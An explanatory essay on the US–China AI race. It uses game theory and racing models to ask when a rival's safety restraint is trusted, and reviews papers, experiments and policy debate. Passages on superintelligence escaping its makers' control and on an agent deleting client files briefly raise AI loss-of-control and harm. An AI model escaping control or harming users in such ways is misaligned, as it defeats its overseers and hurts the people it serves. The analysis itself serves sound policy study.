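# AI Races and Safety Commitments: How a Rival's Restraint Is Read

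## The AI race, safety commitments and the basic games

The AI race is the competition to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence, chiefly between the United States and China and among the companies based there. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, or the superintelligence that might follow soon after. Some officials and researchers think that whoever gets there first could dominate everyone else. Others fear that rushing to get there would be disastrous for the winner too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds the loss of human control over AI to two older dangers of arms races, being overtaken and triggering a war.

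A competitor that shares this fear has a reason to slow down. The effect of slowing down depends on whether its rival sees it as good faith, a trick, or a chance to get ahead.

Restraint here means choosing, for safety's sake, to develop or deploy AI more slowly than one could. A safety commitment is a stated promise by a company or state to test, delay, limit or halt AI development under given conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a company holds back a model it never promised to hold back, or promises a halt and carries on.

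### Who is racing

The United States is the leader and China the follower. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, put the gap at several months or more in his April testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build models on the American side, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and ByteDance are among the companies building them on the Chinese side. Private money funds most of the American work. Chan puts the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion in total, compared with $53 billion over three years at Alibaba.

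Governments still steer AI development. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in 2026 it also began to intervene in American model releases. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, says that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to take a model offline within days of a supposedly voluntary executive order. OpenAI then limited access to its next model at the government's request. Graylin adds that for three or four years, Chinese developers have needed a certificate from the country's internet regulator before releasing a model.

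Neither country is a single player. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Center for Humane Technology that Americans' biggest misconception is that Xi Jinping personally dictates China's AI policy, when companies, laboratories, academics and bureaucrats all have a major influence on it. "China slows down" and "America slows down" are therefore shorthand for the combined actions of many groups. If one American laboratory pauses and its American competitors carry on, the Chinese government may see no slowdown.

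### What counts as restraint

A pause stops capability development for a time, while pacing slows it so that safety work can keep up. Both give up some speed at the frontier, the leading edge of what AI can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing in a September 2026 essay, which Bauschard (2026) criticised in *The Race to What?*

A company gives up less by delaying a model's release, since it loses customers for a while but can keep using the model and training the next one. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and chain together software vulnerabilities on its own. A rival may notice the capability more than the caution. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) quotes a Chinese security analyst who likened the model to a Gatling gun facing people still sharpening their swords.

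Extra testing would cost even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that two nonprofits that test public models have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for similar work at a large company. That is at most 0.1% of the cost of training GPT-6, which is guessed to be $25–75 billion. According to laboratory employees cited in the post, the larger burden is complexity and personnel. Even so, the objection that safety would hand the race to China is much stronger against a pause than against testing.

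Motive matters to the definition as well. In July 2026 a transcript leaked of a meeting between Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, and potential investors. Liang kept returning to "restraint", which meant low margins and open models, as Feng (2026) explains in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. DeepSeek did not confirm the document, though Li and Wen (2026) reported in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institutional investor in the company vouched for it. Liang wanted to hold back commercially to raise the company's chances of building AGI, a motive nearly opposite to that of restraint for safety's sake.

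Commitments to restraint include company frameworks, voluntary accords and state agreements. In a company framework, a developer publishes the tests it will run and what it will do if a model fails them. The developer can usually rewrite the document alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a related promise in *Against racing to AGI*: OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a safety team, disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press accounts, never kept the pledge. In a voluntary accord, several companies make promises together, often at a government's invitation and without legal penalties. State agreements bind governments, at least formally. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026, and Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, expected them to continue the discussion in Shenzhen in November.

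### Whether there is one race

The race is close to official doctrine in Washington. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that both parties share the premise that regulation is acceptable so long as it leaves America able to outcompete China. This premise rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead big enough to allow complete world domination. If AGI confers such an advantage, coming second is a catastrophe, and enormous bets on frontier capability make sense.

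China's government appears to be betting differently. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for the whole economy, and that the industry is running its own races in efficiency, adoption, and robots and other physical uses. Many Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. The state's "AI+" plan, as Graylin describes it, aims to bring AI into 70% of industry within four or five years. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they are convinced AI will transform the economy but are less taken with AGI as a single goal.

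Graylin's best evidence is that China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its own chipmakers, even though, by his estimate, they are probably twice as good as Huawei's. He argues that two runners are in the same race only if they want the same endpoint, and that a country sprinting for AGI would have bought the chips. The refusal does suggest that China isn't sprinting, but it is weaker evidence that China doesn't want AGI, since a government that wanted AGI in ten years and distrusted its American supplier might also have refused them.

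The documents are harder to interpret. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* cites the same plan as proof that AGI is now a national goal, but it infers this from passages about scientific models, AI agents and "AI-native" firms. It has better evidence from local government, including a state-backed institute for general AI founded in Beijing in 2020 and city measures from 2023 that call for new paths to AGI. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean just "general-purpose AI", as the sceptic points out in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a dialogue between a doubter and a believer. But the sceptic concedes that the top leadership's use of the term in 2023 "should make us think".

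Chinese companies' aims are less in doubt. Liang Wenfeng told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the main line to AGI and treats its products as by-products, and Alibaba's chief executive has called superintelligence the ultimate goal. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) consulted a dozen experts in September and found less certainty than before that China was not pursuing AGI. One of them, the economist Martin Chorzempa, said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that expect to piggyback on the Americans' hard work on alignment (getting AI to act as its makers intend) and security. Such a follower can benefit from a leader's pause even if it never tried to come first.

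The contrast is real, but the slogan of two different races overstates it. Chan attributes much of China's push for efficiency to American export controls, which keep the best chips out of its reach. That push may fade if the shortage ends. Adoption is also a core theme of the American plan, as Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* notes. Rendall and colleagues seem about right, as of late 2026, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

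The story of a single race comes partly from companies that stand to gain from it. Transformer traces the pattern back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) says the real race to AGI is among American companies, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the argument that many who promote the story of a US–China race profit from it directly.

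An interested party can still be right. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of the story sincerely believe it, and discloses that its own main funder also financed two think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's China policy. Anthropic, which would benefit from tighter controls on Chinese laboratories, makes a serious case that a close contest would push companies on both sides to skip safety measures before release, though it rejects the word "race" because it sees no finish line. R. David Edelman, a former Obama official, described the race on the Brookings podcast as largely an after-the-fact rationalisation in American policy but a political and economic imperative in China.

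Describing AI development as a race may also help make it one. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the American plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

### Two games

Thompson sets out a chain of reasoning common among people who work on AI safety: America must slow down, it can't unless China does, China won't, and therefore America can't. Game theory separates the second step, a claim about what America would lose by slowing down alone, from the third, a belief about what China will do.

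Suppose that two players each choose once, at the same time, either to restrain or to race. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to represent the case for racing, which they go on to attack. With slightly different numbers from theirs it looks like this, each cell giving the player's own payoff first and the rival's second:

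| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Race** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival restrains, racing yields 5 and restraint yields 4. If the rival races, racing yields 2 and restraint yields 0. Racing is better either way, so a player's best choice doesn't depend on its beliefs about the rival. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Racing then yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, on average, and restraint yields 4*p*. Racing's advantage is 2 − *p*, which is always at least 1. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual restraint, which gives them 4 each instead of 2.

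Now lower the reward for racing alone from 5 to 3 and leave everything else as it was. The result is a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to run off after a hare:

| Stag hunt | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Restraint is now the better reply to a rival that restrains, 4 to 3, but racing is still the better reply to one that races, 2 to 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. Which choice is better depends on *p*. Racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, and restraint again has one of 4*p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above 2/3. At even odds, restraint yields 2 and racing 2.5, so a player races even though it would much prefer mutual restraint.

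A laboratory that restrains loses 2 points if its rival races (0 instead of 2) and gains 1 if its rival also restrains (4 instead of 3), so the threshold is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. This threshold depends on the size of the payoffs, whereas the result in the prisoner's dilemma depends only on their order. If restraining alone gave 1 point instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 1/2. This is one reason to distinguish between kinds of restraint. A laboratory that merely adds tests loses little if its rival doesn't, so it needs less confidence in the rival than one that stops training.

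Which table fits AI depends largely on how much a side would gain by racing alone. If it would gain a decisive strategic advantage at tolerable risk, the first table fits better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt both the advantage and the tolerable risk, and their position is close to the second table. They accept that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and argue that one side can influence what the other does. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely behind an American superintelligence, which would make the gain smaller still. Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real but that he doubts racing would bring a decisive advantage. The dilemma becomes weaker as one gives that doubt more weight.

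When one power slows down, its rival must judge whether the restraint is genuine and will last, and, separately, what it could gain by exploiting that restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival may race harder because it is sure the leader is sincere. In the stag hunt, a rival has nothing to gain from cheating, but it will still race if it thinks the chance that the leader has really slowed down is less than two in three.

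## How competition lowers the care a racer takes

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt give each side only two choices, but most real decisions about safety are matters of degree, such as how many weeks to test a model or how many researchers to take off capability work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled that kind of choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI & Society* published in 2016. Much of the later theory of AI races extends or disputes their model.

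### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* (its skill and resources) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety level enters these probabilities, because no other team switches on its AI.

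A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0, and regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster when it is 1.

A team with no rival would choose complete safety, since it would finish first however slowly it went. Now suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must set its safety below the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader chooses *s*, the follower can win with a safety level just under *s* − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worth the risk as long as

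*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or, rearranged, *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it sets its safety at Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this rule for the case where capabilities are public. The follower's safety is lower than the leader's by the size of the lead, which keeps the two scores level and stops the leader from choosing more safety.

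Take a lead of 0.2, a fifth of what complete safety would cost in speed:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |

The leader wins in every row, and nobody is reckless by temperament. The danger comes entirely from what the follower would do if the leader took more care. With no lead, safety falls to zero at any level of enmity above zero.

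The follower loses by this too. At an enmity of 0.5, it expects a payoff of 0.2. If it could convincingly promise not to overtake, the leader would take complete care and the follower would expect 0.5. At an enmity of 1, where the follower hates losing as much as it hates catastrophe, it expects a payoff of zero either way, so it has no reason to make the promise.

By the same arithmetic, a small increase in the leader's caution can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose that the leader, still at an enmity of 0.5, publicly binds itself to a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.4. The follower then overtakes it with a safety level of about 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 70%. If the leader binds itself to complete safety, the follower wins with a level of about 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

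### Enmity, skill and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, μ. When μ is high, differences in skill and resources usually decide the race, so skimping on precautions gains little. When μ is close to zero, skimping is nearly the only way to get ahead, and the teams take no precautions. Risk always falls as μ rises. The technology largely determines μ, though, and the paper's main suggestion here is to steer research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

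Less enmity also always means less risk. The authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, all of which make a rival's success easier to accept. Enmity in this sense can be high even between parties that bear each other no ill will. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes two sources of enmity, an existing rivalry and a prize so large that losing it would be dangerous. Bitter enemies developing a slightly better fighter jet have little reason to cut corners. On this account, a belief that AGI confers a decisive strategic advantage raises enmity between Washington and Beijing, whatever they otherwise think of each other.

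More teams usually mean more danger. If capabilities are public, with both μ and enmity at 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two tend to be closer together in a larger field. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%, but at a μ of 1 the same change raises it from 56% to 72%.

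### What the racers know about each other

The paper's best-known result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. With *n* teams, a team would have won anyway in one case in *n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk. The gain and the expected loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*).

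If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take less care than stronger ones. With two teams, a team of capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*). If all capabilities are public, safety depends on the size of the lead, as in the worked example.

With two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
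|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. "Racing to the Precipice" said in 2013 that this described AI research fairly well, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The description fits less well now that public benchmarks rank each new AI model.

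The comparison that matters today is between the last two columns, and neither condition is always safer. When enmity and μ are both low, publicity can be safer than secrecy, as in the third row. The body of the paper acknowledges such cases, although it concludes that more information increases the danger. Under secrecy, disaster requires a weak winner, so every team must be weak. With public capabilities, it requires only that the top two teams be close. As μ grows, the chance that all the teams are weak shrinks much faster than the chance of a close finish, so publicity eventually becomes more dangerous.

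This result also depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced it with a contest in which luck plays a part. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores after subtracting safety, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably the higher score wins. A side 0.2 ahead on score wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the side with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the leader's safety provably approaches the lead divided by enmity, as in the older model.

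Decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves a racer's odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether public or private capabilities are riskier. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public capabilities are riskier than private ones when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6 and safer when it is below. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are level cut corners on safety. Luck plays a larger role in less decisive races, and it reduces the temptation to cut corners most when states are nearly level, which is when publicity adds risk.

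Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with Cold War races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without showing anyone the missiles. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Sputnik, launched the same year as the boast, was a public demonstration by a close competitor, and the United States made its own delayed satellite programme a top priority again. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to fit each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, and because the number of missiles a country builds measures its effort, not the precautions it skipped.

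Their account of the atomic bomb comes closer to showing how competition lowers care. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible and of how long it would take. Spending rose steeply and secrecy tightened. Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but the project went ahead with the Trinity test after his colleagues had calculated that this was very improbable.

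AI developers who believe that more computing power reliably produces better AI systems probably see their race as decisive. If they also see a rival a few months behind, they are in the condition that is especially dangerous in both models. Secrecy is an unappealing remedy, partly because it can get in the way of building trust, as Armstrong and colleagues note. In their model, teams choose only once, so none can react to what a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously, and hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Knowing a rival's strength may tempt a racer to cut corners, but the racer needs much the same knowledge to check that the rival has slowed down.

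### When the loser can cause a disaster too

In the older model, only the winner can do harm. That assumption fits a single machine that takes over the world on the day it is switched on, but it fits less well when the second- and third-best AI models also run in millions of places.

In one extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count for up to half of the total, and risk rises in their simulations. Each side gets a smaller share of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. The loser is also likely to be the weaker competitor, which tends to cut more corners. In another extension, the states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. A state that worries less about disaster takes less care, and its more careful rival then lowers its own standards too.

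A longer lead may not be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A leader that hopes to gain time for safety by pulling further ahead would need to know how hostile the competitors are.

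### Many companies with limited resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) replace the one-off safety setting with a budget that each firm divides between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

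In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that builds it, but the firms still race. A firm that stays out will suffer any catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win, Dziuda explained in an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors teach. This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about a technology while spending billions to build it, though it doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere.

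Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it lowers doom risk only when the number of firms is below the same critical number, and raises it above that. With few firms, each can put extra money or computing power into safety as well as speed. Rationing chips for everyone could therefore reduce care in a concentrated industry, a drawback to weigh in proposals to slow AI by limiting computing power.

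The paper also gives more reason for hope about one-sided caution than *Racing to the Precipice* does. If a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. In the older model, the follower treats the leader's extra care as a chance to overtake. This is probably because the top score wins for certain in that model, so a small concession can lose the whole prize. When speed only improves the odds of winning, a rival's caution leaves the outcome open and reduces the pressure to rush.

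### When safety helps a product compete

In all these models safety slows a developer down, but customers often pay for safety. Car makers advertise their crash-test results, and a company whose software agent deletes a client's files will struggle to sell the next version. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) name three forces that can make responsible development profitable: market demand, liability for harm, and regulation. They still think competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, because these forces work badly when buyers can't judge how safe a system is or when the harm falls on other people.

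The model can include this objection if each unit of safety takes away *k* units of speed, after subtracting whatever customers, courts and regulators give back. A team's score is then *c* − *ks*, and the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*ke*), again up to 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and at a *k* of 0.4 it reaches 1. If *k* is zero or negative, safety has no net penalty or helps a team to win, so both teams choose complete safety and there is no race to the bottom.

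Even when the market partly rewards safety, two exactly matched teams still choose no safety at all as long as *k* is above zero. These partial rewards do the most good when one team is somewhat ahead.

The size of *k* depends on the kind of safety. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the ability to check AI agents' work is becoming a company's most defensible advantage, because output is cheap but trust is scarce. They also expect that, as agents do more than people can check, deploying unverified systems will become rational for each company while hidden risks accumulate for everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives non-consensual intimate images as an example of harm that falls on victims rather than on the developer or user. It also warns that a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose market share to less cautious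 competitors.

Customers will therefore pay for reliability, which they notice, and much less for a lower chance of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. The objection holds against the general claim that competition makes products unsafe, but it is much weaker for the disasters that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind, unless liability or regulation makes the developer pay for them in advance.

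Competition can also cause delay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. Premature release is more likely when going first has advantages, and its likelihood increases as the firms' technologies become more similar.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five conditions that make cooperation on safety easier, and each corresponds to a number in the stag hunt. High trust means a higher probability that the rival restrains itself. Shared upside raises the 4 that each side gets from mutual restraint, and shared downside lowers the 2 that each gets from mutual racing. Low exposure raises the 0 that a side gets by restraining itself alone, and low advantage lowers the 3 that it gets by racing alone. If safety sells, the 0 rises and the 3 falls, because a careful company loses less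 to a careless competitor and the careless one gains less.

### Evidence from people and from proteins

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition has this effect on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 341 participants raced in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better. The researchers varied the maximum private risk from 0.1 to 0.9, and participants often chose the unsafe option even at the highest level. Those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead, and participants were more likely to choose it again after both players had done so. Because the game was idealised, it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in an AI laboratory with billions of dollars at stake.

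The best measurements come from structural biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. They used data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how well the proposed shape fits the experimental data. From 128,876 structures solved by X-ray crystallography up to 2018, Hill and Stein kept 20,434, each the first published structure of its protein.

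Hill and Stein couldn't directly observe how much competition a scientist expected, so they estimated each project's potential, since more promising projects should attract more rivals. A project's potential was the number of citations it was likely to receive, given what was known about the protein beforehand, such as its type, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it. Hill and Stein then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th.

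| Outcome | High-potential projects compared with low-potential ones |
|---|---|
| Chance that another team was racing for the same structure | About 4 percentage points higher, from a base of around 6% |
| Time from collecting the data to depositing the structure | More than two months shorter |
| Quality index | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

Controlling for the size and complexity of the molecule, in case important proteins are simply harder to solve, hardly changes the results. Among projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap shrinks to about half a standard deviation but remains clear, while the difference in speed is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence for lower quality is therefore stronger than the evidence for haste, partly because the archive doesn't record the months that scientists spend growing crystals before they collect data.

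Publicly funded structural-genomics groups offer a comparison that strengthens the case that competition is the cause. They solve proteins to fill gaps in the archive and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of other groups' structures. If difficulty explained the pattern, the quality of their work would fall as steeply with a protein's potential as it does for other groups, but it doesn't. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment across several sciences, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

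The setting resembles an AI race in that the winner takes most of the credit and extra care requires more time. The race lowers quality even though teams can't see each other's progress. But protein scientists can repair the damage, unlike the racers in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, who get no second attempt. Later teams eventually recover most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at roughly $120,000 each, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

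## When it pays to pause and when it pays to race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said that he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a paper by two economists, opens with this exchange.

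A player that is sure its rival will pause still races in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the stag hunt. At face value, Hassabis and Amodei were describing a stag hunt. It is less clear whether governments would also pause if they were sure their rivals would, or how dangerous AI would have to be before they did.

### The dispute over which game it is

The case for seeing the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma rests on relative power. In Catalini and colleagues' model, each government values its capability relative to its rival's above absolute safety. A government that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument without the mathematics in 2024. He wrote that governments alarmed enough to take AI safety seriously would also realise that being months behind could mean being behind for good,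 which would make any treaty unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, quotes and disputes his argument.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would overwhelm a nuclear-armed rival, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that each state should prefer that neither builds it. They argue that the prospect of defeat would give the rival a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would hold enormous power over their own country, which in America's case could end liberal democracy. A race makes all three dangers more likely.

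Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual racing. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above one in nine, compared with two in three in the earlier stag hunt. This is why they think imperfect verification could be good enough. But the threshold is low because they set the payoff for mutual restraint at 10, a number they chose to represent how much better that outcome would be.

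They accept that a rational state would sometimes race. In one of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build, despite the danger to humanity. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10%.

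One model contains both games. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, let two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the second *B*. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances, but a country at the baseline pace has only a chance *x*, below one half, against an accelerating rival. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* when AGI arrives. Accelerating against a baseline rival is therefore worth it when

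(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, but if *c* is the larger side, it is a stag hunt. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.25, the game changes from one to the other when the cost *c* equals 2.

The forum post reaches a similar result from the probability of disaster. Suppose that nothing changes if neither side builds, and that disaster is *n* times as bad as victory is good. Racing against a restrained rival is then worse than pausing when the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + *n*). This threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as victory is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, because a rival that has really stopped can't win. Some commenters questioned the ratio, though. One pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may put a very high value on building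 it soon.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the strongest case against restraint. Two rivals are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. A disaster would hurt both, whoever caused it, so the harm reduces the payoffs from going first and going second equally and doesn't affect the choice between them. A worse disaster therefore lowers the expected payoff from deployment without delaying it. This widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss. Tan also expects smaller accidents to deter nobody, since the prize for winning would be the same. A Lowy Institute commentary illustrates this logic with a product that has a 50% chance of exploding. It argues that nobody would build the product in a normal market, but states might if it could win them the world.

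Tan's conclusion is closer to RAND's than it looks. In RAND's model, a country facing an accelerating rival incurs *c* whatever it does, so it always does better to accelerate too. The same is true of the forum post's payoffs as long as disaster isn't certain. In all three models, then, a shared danger doesn't deter a player whose rival is sure to race. Tan treats the rival's racing as given, while Abraham and colleagues treat it as a choice. The danger also affects a country's decision if its own restraint changes the total risk, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, where building brings a 10% risk and waiting a 20% one.

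Tan suggests two ways to discourage racing: making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, and sharing the winner's prize. In the two-player model, the liability has to be twice the loss each player would suffer in a disaster. Sharing the prize works by making defeat more tolerable, much as lower enmity does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

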